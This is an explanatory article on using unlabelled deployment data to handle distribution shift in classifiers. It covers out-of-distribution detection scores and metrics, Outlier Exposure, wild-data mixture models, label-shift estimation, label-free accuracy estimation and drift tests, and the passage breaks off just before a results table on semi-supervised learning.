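# Using unlabelled data from deployment to prepare a model for distribution shift

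## What wild data is and what it contains

A classifier learns from labelled examples, but the inputs it receives after deployment are unlabelled and seldom look exactly like the training data. Operators swap cameras, seasons change, and objects appear that nobody considered when choosing the classes. Such a difference between the training data and later inputs is called a distribution shift, and it usually makes the classifier less accurate.

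Wild data is the stream of unlabelled inputs that a model receives in deployment. It takes little effort to collect, because the system produces it by running. Nobody knows exactly what it contains. Developers hope that today's inputs resemble tomorrow's closely enough that training on them will prepare the model for the shift.

### A car in the snow, and a deer

*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a driving model trained only on images of sunny weather. If its classes are car, lorry and bicycle, another image of a car in sunny weather is in-distribution (ID), meaning it comes from the distribution that produced the labelled training data. An input from any other distribution is out-of-distribution (OOD).

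An image of a car in the snow is OOD, but the classifier should still label it "car". This is covariate shift, in which known classes appear under changed input conditions. If a deer steps onto the road, none of the three labels fits, so the model should reject the image instead of picking one. This is semantic shift, and an input like the deer, from a class absent from training, is an outlier. In a self-driving car, rejection could mean warning the driver and handing over control, the response that *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes for objects the system never saw in training.

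Formally, both shifts change the joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and labels Y. Covariate shift changes P(X) but not the rule that links inputs to labels. Semantic shift adds new labels, which changes P(Y), and it also changes P(X) because deer look different from cars. Much of the difficulty in using wild data arises because both shifts change the inputs and wild data contains only inputs.

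The type of shift an input represents also depends on the classifier. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) uses photographs of house numbers as covariate-shifted inputs for a model trained on handwritten digits. The same photographs are outliers for a model trained to classify only animals and vehicles.

The two shifts give rise to two tasks. OOD generalisation means classifying inputs correctly under covariate shift, and OOD detection means rejecting inputs from unknown classes. For classification, open-set recognition is more or less another name for OOD detection. Bai and colleagues remark that researchers had mostly pursued the two tasks separately, but the goals conflict. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) compares seven detection algorithms, none of which could reject a large share of unknown-class images without also rejecting many covariate-shifted images that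 the classifier had labelled correctly. In the road example, a detector strict enough to reject the deer also rejects many snowy cars.

Researchers use the term "OOD" inconsistently. Yang, Zhou and Liu found no consensus in the detection literature on how to treat covariate shift. Test sets either excluded covariate-shifted inputs or counted them as OOD. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes later attempts to classify each of these inputs as ID or OOD, with each attempt using its own definition. Bai and colleagues call a snowy car OOD but still want the detector to accept it, as they explain in a footnote. Readers therefore need to know which kind of shift a claim refers to before they can interpret the statement that a system "detects OOD inputs".

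### Scores, thresholds and error rates

An OOD detector is a function that accepts an input as ID or rejects it as an outlier. The classifier labels only the inputs that the detector accepts. Most detectors compute one number per input and compare it with a threshold. The obvious choice is the classifier's confidence, the largest of its softmax probabilities, but this can be extremely high even for inputs that resemble nothing in the training data.

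Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score instead. A classifier with K classes produces K raw outputs, or logits, f_1(x) to f_K(x), before softmax turns them into probabilities. In its simplest form the energy is

E(x) = −log [exp f_1(x) + … + exp f_K(x)]

and lower values indicate familiar inputs. Suppose a sunny car produces the logits 9, 2 and 1, and the deer produces 4, −3 and −4. The gaps between the logits are the same in both cases, so softmax gives both images a top probability of about 0.999. The energies are −9.0 and −4.0. Softmax has thrown away the overall level of the outputs, which was the only thing that told the two images apart.

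This happens because the logarithm of the top softmax probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. On familiar inputs the energy tends to be lower and the largest logit higher, so the two partly cancel. Liu and colleagues give an example from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier assigned a CIFAR-10 image and an image of a house number softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

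A detector's error rates depend on which class counts as positive. The wild-data literature treats ID as positive, so a false positive is an outlier that the detector accepted as ID. This can seem backwards to readers who think of detection as raising an alarm. FPR95 is the share of outliers accepted as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, and lower is better.

Here is the calculation on invented scores. Twenty sunny test images come first: seventeen have energies of −7.5 or lower, and the other three score −6.8, −6.0 and −4.1. A threshold that accepts energies up to −6.0 lets in nineteen of the twenty, which is 95%. Ten deer images score as follows:

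−7.2, −6.4, −5.8, −5.1, −4.9, −4.4, −3.8, −3.1, −2.6, −1.9

The first two fall below the threshold, so the detector accepts two of the ten deer and FPR95 is 20%. The threshold does not depend on the deer, so a developer can set it without any outliers.

AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random ID input as more familiar than a random outlier, so it needs no threshold. Twenty sunny images and ten deer make 200 pairs. The sunny image has the lower energy in 191 of them, so AUROC is 95.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing. A detector with this AUROC can still let through one deer in five once a threshold is set.

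Some papers, including *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of detection methods, count outliers as positive instead. This doesn't change AUROC, but FPR95 becomes the share of ID inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of outliers, so FPR95 can measure different errors in different papers. With only ten deer, the detector has to catch all ten, which means rejecting three of the twenty sunny images, so FPR95 is 15%.

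By these measures, the energy score is a good default, but its advantage is limited. On Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier, it cut average FPR95 across six outlier sets from 51.0% to 33.0%, though AUROC got worse on two of them. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, energy and softmax confidence perform almost equally on CIFAR-10, with AUROCs of 87.6% and 88.0% respectively on outliers that resemble the training images, and 91.2% and 90.7% on more distant ones. Covariate shift makes the results worse. On the digits benchmark of Yang, Zhou and Liu, an energy-based detector accepted every input, including the outliers.

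Neither measure covers the snowy car, so Bai and colleagues report FPR95 alongside two accuracies, one on ID inputs and one on covariate-shifted inputs. But if a snowy car scores −5.5, the classifier may label it correctly while the detector rejects it, and none of the three figures reflects that mistake. Zhang and colleagues count such a rejection as an error in what they call full-spectrum evaluation, which adds covariate-shifted images to the ID test set.

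### Two models of the mixture

Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, described wild data as a mixture of two distributions:

P_wild = (1 − π) P_in + π P_out

Each wild input comes from the outlier distribution P_out with probability π, where 0 < π ≤ 1, and otherwise from the training distribution P_in. This is Huber's contamination model from 1964. *Medix* (2025), a method that uses wild data to help detect outliers, still starts from it.

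Snow has no proper place in it. A snowy car doesn't come from P_in, so the two-part model can only count it with the deer. Bai and colleagues gave it a term of its own:

P_wild = (1 − π_c − π_s) P_in + π_c P_covariate + π_s P_semantic

Here π_c is the share of covariate-shifted inputs and π_s the share of outliers. In 10,000 wild images, the expected counts for some typical shares are these:

| Shares | Sunny cars and other ID inputs | Known classes in snow | Deer and other outliers |
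|---|---|---|---|
| π = 0.05 | 9,500 | no separate term | 500 |
| π = 0.1 | 9,000 | no separate term | 1,000 |
| π_c = 0.1, π_s = 0.1 | 8,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| π_c = 0.5, π_s = 0.1 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |

The last row is the default in Bai and colleagues' experiments. One of their captions swaps the two shares, but the text and the matching results elsewhere confirm the values given here. They keep π_s at 0.1 because they expect unknown classes to be rarer than covariate shift. With these shares, a training batch of 128 wild images contains about 51 familiar images, 64 covariate-shifted ones and 13 outliers, with no labels to distinguish them.

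Both equations assume that the familiar part of the stream has the same class proportions as the training set, so they don't cover a road where lorries are twice as common. Such a change in class proportions is called label shift, which *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists as a separate kind of shift. The equations also assume that each part's share of the mixture stays fixed, although real weather changes. *Temp-SCONE* (2025) extends the three-part mixture to data that changes over time.

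The "wild" data in these experiments is also more controlled than the name suggests. Bai and colleagues assembled their main mixture from CIFAR-10 images, CIFAR-10 images with added noise, and outliers from other public image sets, such as one of house numbers. Katz-Samuels and colleagues built theirs in a similar way. Because the researchers made the mixtures themselves, they know the true share of each kind of data and can check their results, which a developer with a real stream of data can't do.

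### The older practice: a clean set of outliers

Before anyone trained on wild data, developers who wanted example outliers had to collect them offline and remove any in-distribution (ID) examples. Such a collection is called an auxiliary outlier set. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) lists scraping, curating and downloading as ways to obtain the data.

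To clean the auxiliary data for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues removed 203 of 800 candidate categories because they were too close to the CIFAR classes. They provided no auxiliary set for ImageNet-1K, partly because they could hardly find images that didn't overlap with the test outliers.

The main method that uses such a set is Outlier Exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, introduced. It trains the classifier to be unconfident on the auxiliary outliers, in the expectation that it will then be unconfident on other outliers too. The procedure usually starts from a finished classifier and fine-tunes it on a sum of two losses:

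average of −log p_y(x) over labelled ID data + λ × average of H(U; p(x)) over auxiliary outliers

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, which is low when the correct label y gets a high probability p_y. In the second term, H is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution U and the classifier's probabilities p(x), and it is smallest when every class gets the same probability. With three classes, a deer that gets probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has a cross-entropy of about 3.08. If each probability is one third, the cross-entropy is at its minimum of 1.10. The weight λ was 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text. At test time, the detector rejects inputs with low softmax confidence.

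Exposure to auxiliary images during training raised AUROC, averaged over many kinds of outlier kept out of training, from 89.3% to 97.8% for a CIFAR-10 classifier and from 73.1% to 87.9% for a CIFAR-100 classifier. The auxiliary images didn't have to resemble the test outliers. For example, a house-number classifier exposed to natural photographs got better at rejecting emojis.

The choice of auxiliary set still mattered. Training on ID images with added noise did not help the network detect other outliers, and using CIFAR-10 as the auxiliary set barely helped a CIFAR-100 classifier. Variety helped more than volume, and 50,000 images worked nearly as well as a far larger pool. Outlier Exposure helped less on a bigger problem in Zhang and colleagues' later benchmark. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it raised AUROC only from 83.3% to 84.8% on outliers close to the training classes, and lowered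 it from 90.1% to 89.0% on distant ones.

Liu and colleagues used the same auxiliary set but changed the training target. Their loss penalises ID images whose energy is above one margin and outliers whose energy is below another. On CIFAR-10, this reduced average FPR95 to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for Outlier Exposure and 33.0% for the energy score without outlier training. Training on example outliers clearly helps, provided suitable ones are available.

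Katz-Samuels and colleagues point out that an outlier set assembled offline may match the outliers of a particular deployment poorly and takes a lot of labour to clean. A web scrape may contain no images of deer at dusk through a wet windscreen, while the car's own camera records such scenes. They argue that wild data often matches test conditions much better, though this depends on how stable those conditions are. Wild data also needs no annotation. But it mixes familiar images with outliers, whereas Outlier Exposure requires a set that contains only outliers. At π = 0.1, nine in ten of the images that the second loss term treats as outliers would be familiar, so training would push the classifier to be both confident and uncertain about the same kind of image, such as a car in sunshine.

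## Collecting wild data and checking that it matches later conditions

Katz-Samuels and colleagues say that developers can collect wild data "almost for free" once a classifier is running. Someone still has to decide which inputs to keep and for how long, and those decisions affect how closely the stored data resembles the inputs the model receives later.

### Which inputs end up in the log

If a car's camera takes ten pictures a second at 200 kilobytes each, two hours of driving produces 14.4 gigabytes of data. A thousand such cars, each driven two hours a day, produce 14.4 terabytes a day, which is more than most developers will want to keep.

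A random sample is the safest choice because it preserves the shares in the mixture. If 5% of the images in the stream show deer, roughly 5% of the sample will too. Storing only the images that the detector rejects would save disk space but bias the log. The detector in the earlier FPR95 example rejected 5% of sunny images and 80% of deer. From 10,000 images that include 500 deer, it would log 475 sunny images and 400 deer, raising the outlier share from 5% to 46%. But the log would miss the other 100 deer, which are the mistakes that training should correct. The 475 sunny images would not be representative either, so they would no longer follow P_in and neither mixture equation would describe the log. A developer can still store rejected images, as long as they stay separate from the random sample.

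Users also affect what the log contains. Drivers may leave the car at home in heavy snow. A driver who spots a deer may brake and take over. If the system records only while it is steering, the recording then stops just before the useful part. People who agree to recording may drive on different roads from people who refuse.

The logging period also affects how well wild data matches later conditions. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical hospital that trains a pneumonia classifier in August, on X-rays of which 0.1% show pneumonia. In January, the classifier reports pneumonia in 5% of patients. Wild data collected in autumn would contain very few of the pneumonia cases seen in winter. A longer log covers more seasons but also includes more images of conditions that won't return. Timestamps let a developer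 separate out those images later.

Consent is also a concern, because road images contain faces and number plates, and X-rays belong to patients. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) warn in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* that indefinite access to sensitive training data might violate privacy regulations, and that small devices may have no room to store it. A log of wild inputs raises the same concerns. If the operator has to delete recordings after 30 days, nobody can compare this winter's data with last winter's. Even without labelling costs, the developer still has to pay for storage and permissions.

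### What a mismatch costs

Katz-Samuels and colleagues used WOODS, their own training method, to test how much it matters whether the outliers in the wild data resemble later ones. Their classifier was trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and the wild data had an outlier share of π = 0.1. In the stationary setting, the wild and test outliers came from the same distribution, so a model tested on house numbers also had house numbers in its wild data. In the non-stationary setting, the wild outliers came from 300K Random Images, a miscellaneous collection of small pictures, while the test outliers came from the same five sets as before.

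The figures are FPR95 in per cent, so lower is better:

| Test outliers | WOODS, wild outliers from the same set | WOODS, wild outliers from 300K Random Images | Energy score, no wild data |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.52 | 71.67 | 85.82 |
| Scenes, resized (LSUN-R) | 0.38 | 59.27 | 79.47 |
| Scenes, cropped (LSUN-C) | 0.93 | 15.03 | 35.32 |
| Textures | 17.92 | 61.38 | 79.41 |
| Places (Places365) | 37.90 | 64.19 | 80.56 |
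| Average | 11.53 | 54.31 | 72.12 |

The five results in the non-stationary column have a plain mean of about 54.3%, which the paper doesn't report. Mismatched wild data beats no wild data on every set, but on average it keeps less than a third of the improvement.

The two experiments differ in more than mismatch. The stationary models trained for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, and the non-stationary ones for 50. The random images are also hard to separate from CIFAR-100. Even when the test outliers came from that same collection, so that nothing was mismatched, FPR95 was 55.51%. Some of the gap between 11.53% and 54.3% probably comes from this difficulty, but the experiments don't measure how much.

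The gap also remains when the familiar images are removed. At π = 1.0, where the wild data contains only outliers, the five non-stationary results still average 46.6%.

The energy score is also a fairly weak baseline here. The Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an input lies from the training classes in the network's internal features, averaged 59.63% without any wild data. On the resized scenes it reached 21.23%, far better than the 59.27% for WOODS with mismatched outliers. A developer who expects the outliers to change should compare against several detectors that need no wild data before collecting a log.

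A method can also do well in the stationary setting because it relies heavily on the match between the wild data and later conditions. Katz-Samuels and colleagues tried a variant with a small separate network for detection, which cut the stationary average to 7.80%. They expected this variant to do worse than the energy-based version when the outliers change, and it did in some of their experiments. The energy score works reasonably well before it has any outliers to train on, while a new detection network initially performs no better than chance.

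Real deployments probably fall between the two settings. Deer come back every autumn, but last year's log contains none of this year's delivery robots.

### Unlabelled data from real applications

WILDS is a good source of shifts that researchers didn't construct themselves. It is a benchmark of ten datasets in which the test data comes from, for example, new hospitals, cameras or countries. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) considered what unlabelled data a developer could realistically obtain for each dataset. Hospitals accumulate microscope slides in their normal work, and satellites photograph the whole world. Hundreds of thousands of camera traps take pictures of passing animals, but people have labelled the images from only a small subset. Unlabelled data typically isn't available for a task on genetically altered cells.

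The team added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the datasets. They then compared ordinary supervised training, which uses only the labelled data, with seven methods that also learn from unlabelled inputs, although not every method suited every dataset. The measure differs from row to row, but higher is always better:

| Task and measure | Source of unlabelled data | Supervised training | Best method with unlabelled data |
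|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue slides, accuracy | The test hospital | 82.0 | 91.4 |
| Land use from satellites, accuracy in the worst region | The test years | 34.8 | 37.8 |
| Animal species, macro F1 | Other cameras | 32.2 | 32.1 |
| Wealth from satellites, correlation | The test countries | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Wheat heads in field images, accuracy | The test fields | 50.5 | 49.3 |
| Activity of molecules, average precision | The test group of molecules | 28.3 | 27.5 |
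| Toxic comments, accuracy for the worst group | Other comments | 66.6 | 66.9 |
| Product reviews, accuracy at the 10th percentile of reviewers | The test reviewers | 54.2 | 53.9 |

Only the tumour and land-use tasks show a clear gain, even though the last column shows the best of several methods. On the tumour slides, four of the six methods were less accurate than supervised training, with one at 67.7%. Data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, had already raised supervised accuracy on that task from 70.8% to 82.0%, a larger gain than the unlabelled slides added afterwards.

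In the animal task, the unlabelled images contained useful information even though none of the 3,215 cameras they came from were among the test cameras. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a supervised model with the true labels of those images, its score rose from 32.2 to 44.0. Without those labels, no method improved on supervised training. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that the difference between cameras may be one reason, but the methods also failed to extract the useful information in the images. Unlabelled data didn't help in the wealth, wheat and molecule tasks either, although it came from the test conditions, which also suggests a problem with the methods.

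So wild data that matches later conditions may improve a model, but it isn't guaranteed to. WILDS also measures only how well models predict, not whether they can reject outliers, so we can learn little about the deer from these results.

### Why inputs alone can't settle the question

A developer can check whether a log of unlabelled inputs still matches current conditions by comparing it with a batch of newer inputs. With enough inputs, a statistical test can detect that the inputs have changed, but not that the correct label for a given input has changed, because only the training data has labels.

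In two hypothetical worlds, A and B, a car records the same 10,000 images. Of these, 1,000 show a small three-wheeled delivery vehicle, which the classifier always labels "bicycle". It labels 8,550 (95%) of the other 9,000 correctly.

- In world A these vehicles count as bicycles. The classifier is right about all of them, and its accuracy is 95.5%.
- In world B they form a class of their own, which the model should reject. The classifier is wrong about all of them, and its accuracy is 85.5%.

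The images in worlds A and B are identical, so every energy score, cluster and drift test is the same in both. The vehicles count as bicycles under covariate shift in world A, where the outlier share is zero, and as outliers in world B, where it is 10%. Nobody can therefore work out even the composition of the data, π_c and π_s, from the images without assuming something about where the known classes end.

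Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose a developer perfectly knows both the training distribution of inputs and labels and the new distribution of inputs. If the classifier can be any function, its new accuracy is identifiable, meaning that this knowledge fixes a single value, only if the assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible rule P(Y | X) linking the new inputs to labels. Logging more images doesn't remove this requirement, because the theorem already assumes an unlimited number of them.

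Accuracy can fall even if the inputs don't change. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an example in which random errors corrupt the labels while the distribution of inputs stays the same. Comparing old and new inputs would not reveal this shift.

How much this matters depends on the data. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024), input shifts dominate in computer vision, because people label different images consistently. Changes in how labels depend on inputs are common in tables, where important variables may be missing. This is mildly reassuring for a driving system, though new types of vehicle could change how objects should be labelled.

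### What an assumption makes possible

Unlabelled data can give a definite answer under the right assumption. Lipton and colleagues assume strict label shift, where class frequencies change but each class looks the same as before. In their pneumonia example, more people fall ill in January but the disease produces the same X-rays.

Take a classifier with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.2, both measured on labelled data. Under label shift these rates still hold. If the classifier now calls 55% of inputs positive, the prevalence ρ, or true share of positives, must satisfy

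0.55 = 0.9ρ + 0.2(1 − ρ)

so ρ = (0.55 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 50%. The raw count of 55% was too high because false alarms outnumbered missed cases.

The method extends to any number of classes. A confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each prediction for each true class, replaces the two rates, and the developer solves one equation per class. Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true frequencies as the amount of data grows. The amount needed depends on how well the classifier separates the classes. In the example above, an error of two percentage points in the 55% shifts the answer by about three points. If the two rates were only 0.1 apart, the same error would shift it by twenty points.

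The proof also requires that every class in the new data appeared in training, and outliers break that condition. Suppose 45% of the inputs are positive, 45% are negative and 10% are outliers that the classifier labels positive. It then labels 59.5% of all inputs positive, and the equation gives a prevalence of 56%. The developer cannot tell from this calculation that 10% of the inputs belong to neither class.

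Choosing the wrong assumption can be just as costly. Lipton and colleagues ask what would happen if cough were the only feature available for diagnosing pneumonia. With the same rates as before, 90% of pneumonia patients cough, and so do 20% of everyone else. Say that 10% of the training patients had pneumonia, and that the classifier predicts pneumonia for anyone who coughs. Now 55% of new patients cough. There are at least two explanations:

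- **An epidemic has started.** Pneumonia is more common but its symptoms are the same, so this is label shift. The prevalence is 50% and the classifier is wrong about 15% of patients.
- **The clinic now gives priority to people who cough.** The chance that a coughing patient has pneumonia is still one in three, as it was in training, so this is covariate shift. The prevalence is 19% and the classifier is wrong about 37% of patients.

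The unlabelled data is identical in both cases. Garg and colleagues construct a similar formal example, in which any method that estimates the error correctly under label shift must get it wrong under covariate shift, and vice versa. A developer has to use knowledge of the clinic to decide which shift has occurred.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

No method can work for every shift, so it matters how well a method works on the shifts that tend to occur. Garg and colleagues proposed Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), which estimates accuracy on unlabelled images and takes only a few lines of code. The developer first measures accuracy on held-out labelled images from the training distribution. If the classifier gets 92% of 1,000 images right, the developer picks the confidence threshold that leaves 80 images below it, the same as the number of errors. The developer then applies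 the same threshold to new images. If 1,900 of 10,000 fall below it, the estimated accuracy is 81%.

ATC often estimates accuracy surprisingly well. With entropy instead of plain confidence, and after a standard correction for overconfidence, its estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points on new versions of ImageNet and 2.7 on the WILDS satellite images of land use. On the WILDS comments, however, ATC was off by about seven points.

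The errors grow when images of a known class show subtypes absent from training, such as an unfamiliar breed for a dog classifier. Garg and colleagues tested this using broad classes built from ImageNet. On 17 animal classes, the average error was 4.2 points for familiar subtypes and 11.4 for new ones. On 26 object classes, the averages were 10.3 and 18.3 points, respectively. ATC still beat the other methods tested, but an estimate that is off by 18 points is too inaccurate to show whether a model is safe to keep running.

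Outliers should make the accuracy estimate even worse. If the classifier is confident that a deer is a bicycle, the image counts as above the threshold and raises the estimated accuracy.

Later methods use other information. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that earlier methods rely too heavily on the outputs of the model under test, whose biases grow as the data shifts. Its method, FRAP, combines those outputs with predictions from an outside foundation model (a large model trained on broad data). It then measures how often the original model agrees with the combination. The paper reports consistent improvements over earlier methods. An outside model helps if it makes different mistakes, but it would still give the same answer in worlds A and B.

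*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) estimates a detector's error rate by comparing its outputs with the class frequencies in the training data. Most of the estimates fall within 0.1 of the true error rate, which is accurate enough to detect a collapse in performance but of little use for telling an error rate of 0.05 from one of 0.10. The training frequencies may also be a poor reference if the mix of objects in front of the radar changes.

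*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied these estimates under strong assumptions about where the change comes from, usually that P(Y | X) stays fixed. The paper considers cases where the population changes and data quality drops at the same time, which seems closer to the situation of a car with a dirty lens on an unfamiliar road.

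Nguyen and colleagues proposed D3M, which has the more modest goal of raising an alarm rather than producing an estimate. It measures disagreement between plausible versions of the same model, using a network whose last layer represents a range of possible weights. It draws many sets of predictions on batches of held-out familiar inputs and records how often the most divergent set disagrees with the main model. After deployment, it repeats the calculation on new inputs and raises an alarm if the disagreement is unusually high. The device doesn't need to store any training data. Nguyen and colleagues prove that D3M detects harmful shifts and raises no alarm for harmless ones, but only under assumptions about the shift and the correct labels, so the two-worlds problem remains.

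*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) counts a shift as harmful only when the model's expected loss rises too far above its normal level. Its method tests for this continuously while limiting false alarms.

### A drift test to run

Checking whether the inputs have changed is easier than estimating accuracy. One way is to train a classifier to tell older inputs from newer ones. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023), a review, traces the use of classifiers for such comparisons to 2004, and *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) developed the idea for modern classifiers. For the driving example, the steps are:

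1. Take equal numbers of images from the log and from the most recent period. Mark the old ones 0 and the new ones 1.
2. Split the images into two halves, keeping each drive entirely in one half. Frames taken a tenth of a second apart are almost the same picture, and a classifier could otherwise score well just by recognising the drive.
3. Train a classifier on one half to predict the mark.
4. Count its correct answers on the other half and compare them with guessing.

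If nothing has changed, a classifier trained to tell the collected images from later ones gets about 500 of 1,000 test images right. It gets 527 or more right less than 5% of the time, so a score that high is evidence of drift. With only 100 test images, the threshold rises from 52.7% to 59%. Both thresholds assume independent images, so a log of a few long drives needs a higher one.

This test is poor at detecting rare outliers. Suppose the new data is the same as the old except that 10% of it shows deer. Even a perfect classifier can only pick out the deer, since the other new images look just like old ones. It gets all the old images right and a tenth of the new ones, for an accuracy of 55%. That is high enough to detect the difference with 1,000 test images but not with 100. If deer make up 1% of the new data, the best possible accuracy is 50.5%, and even 1,000 images aren't enough.

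Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, measured how well such tests detect many artificial shifts in images of digits and everyday objects. The old-versus-new classifier detected 21% of the shifts from 100 new images and 67% from 10,000. A test that needs less compute, which compares the existing classifier's softmax outputs on old and new images one class at a time, detected 47% from 100 images and 79% from 10,000. When only 10% of the images had shifted, this second test detected 25% of the shifts from 100 images and 66% from 10,000. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection may suit that situation better. This is a problem for a developer who wants to use the drift test to check the data for training an outlier detector.

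Running a test every day creates false alarms. At a 5% error rate, thirty independent daily tests have a 79% chance of raising at least one. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated a month of monitoring on a table of census data. With no drift, an old-versus-new classifier raised an alarm on an average of 3.0 of 30 days when each day brought 50 records, and on 0.4 days with 200 records. Fewer false alarms came with lower sensitivity. When Singh gradually shifted people's ages, the classifier raised an alarm on at most 46% of the days with drift and missed the smaller shifts. The study is small and covers one dataset, but it gives a good reason to use large batches and to try the test on unchanged data.

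An alarm doesn't mean that the model has got worse. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, notes that checks on the input distribution can detect shifts that don't affect performance. Rabanser and colleagues found such a shift in COIL-100, a set of photographs of objects from all angles. They used photographs from one half of the turn as the old data and those from the other half as the new. Their tests detected the change, but the classifier's accuracy didn't suffer. The tests even detected a shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes slanted a little differently.

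Passing the test shows only that this classifier couldn't separate these images. The two periods could still differ, because the outliers may be too rare to show up or the correct labels may have changed while the images stayed the same. The test also compares two periods that are already over, whereas the developer cares about the next one. Running it between successive months of the log gives some idea of how fast conditions usually change. If October and November differ clearly, a model trained on November's data may not be ready for December.

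Resolving the remaining doubt takes labels, but only a small number. A random sample of 300 labelled images is enough to estimate an accuracy near 90% to within about 3.4 percentage points. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the images that the old-versus-new classifier most confidently places in the new period, and checking the deployed model on those. In their experiments, labelling between one in a thousand and one in a hundred of the images was enough to approximate the new accuracy well. A person looking through those images would also see the delivery vehicles, and could decide whether they count as bicycles.

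## What goes wrong when the data contains the outliers to be detected

Even a log that matches later conditions perfectly contains unlabelled images of deer, which the model should detect as outliers. Training on every image as if it showed a known class teaches the model to accept deer, while training on every image as if it showed an outlier teaches it to reject cars in sunny weather.

### How outliers become familiar

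Semi-supervised learning trains a classifier on a small labelled set and a larger unlabelled one. In one common form, self-training, the model predicts a class for each unlabelled input, keeps the predictions whose probability exceeds a threshold, and trains on these "pseudo-labels" as if they were correct.

The threshold can let outliers through because the model can be confident about them. The earlier deer, with logits of 4, −3 and −4, gets a probability of 0.999 for "car", so it is added to the training set with that label. *C-Score* (2026) notes that once the unlabelled data contains outliers, a confident prediction no longer guarantees a valid label, and outliers enter training in the same way as familiar inputs.

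Pseudo-labels also affect the energy score. Suppose a training step of size η acts directly on the logits. With the usual classification loss, it changes the logit of class k by η(t_k − p_k), where t_k is 1 for the pseudo-label and 0 for every other class. For a small step, the energy changes by about

−η (p_y − Σ p_k²)

where p_y is the probability of the pseudo-label. If the pseudo-label is the model's most probable class, the bracket can't be negative, because Σ p_k² is a weighted average of the probabilities and p_y is the largest of them. The energy therefore falls or stays the same, and low energy is what marks an input as familiar.

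The step is tiny at a probability of 0.999, but it is usually larger in FixMatch, a widely used method that takes the pseudo-label from a lightly altered copy of the image and trains on a heavily altered one, where the model is usually less sure. Suppose the heavily altered deer has logits of 2.1, 1.0 and 1.0, which give "car" a probability of 0.60 and an energy of −2.61. A step with η = 1 changes the logits to 2.5, 0.8 and 0.8. The probability rises to 0.73 and the energy falls to −2.81, so the deer looks more familiar on both scores. A real network uses the same weights for every image, so other deer are likely to shift too, and more of them may pass the threshold in the next round.

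Some methods use entropy minimisation, which rewards confident predictions on all unlabelled inputs without assigning them labels. On an outlier such as a deer, this is the opposite of Outlier Exposure, which rewards uncertainty.

A similar problem arises when a developer fits a model of normal inputs to the log and rejects whatever lies far from it. Suppose one number summarises each image, with mean 0 for familiar images, mean 6 for deer, and standard deviation 1 for both. A detector fitted to familiar images alone, with a cut-off three standard deviations above the mean, accepts about one deer in a thousand. Fitting the detector to a log that is 10% deer raises the fitted mean to 0.6 and the fitted standard deviation to 2.06. The cut-off then moves from 3 to 6.8, and the detector accepts 78% of deer.

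### Experiments with unknown classes in the unlabelled data

*Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical developer who wants to tell ten faces apart and has only a few photographs of each. The developer might add a large collection of random people's faces to help, but it would almost certainly include none of the ten.

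Oliver and colleagues tested such a mismatch by training a classifier on six animal classes from CIFAR-10, with 400 labelled images per class. The unlabelled images came from four classes, and the researchers varied how many of those four were among the six. Adding mismatched data could make the classifier less accurate than training on the labelled images alone. When the labelled and unlabelled images both covered all ten classes, the best method had cut the error rate from 20.3% to 13.1%. The researchers didn't retune the methods for the mismatched data and acknowledge that doing so might have narrowed the gap.

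*Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2025) identifies a flaw in many later tests. Those tests kept the unlabelled set at a fixed size, so each added image of an unknown class replaced one of a known class. Accuracy might therefore have dropped because the model lost useful images. The 2018 experiment also replaced known classes with unknown ones. Losing useful images could explain why the benefit of unlabelled data shrank in that experiment, but not why accuracy fell below that of a model trained without any.

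He and colleagues kept the known-class images fixed and only added unknown ones. They used five CIFAR-10 classes as known and five as unknown, with 100 labels in total. The table gives accuracy on the known classes, in per cent:

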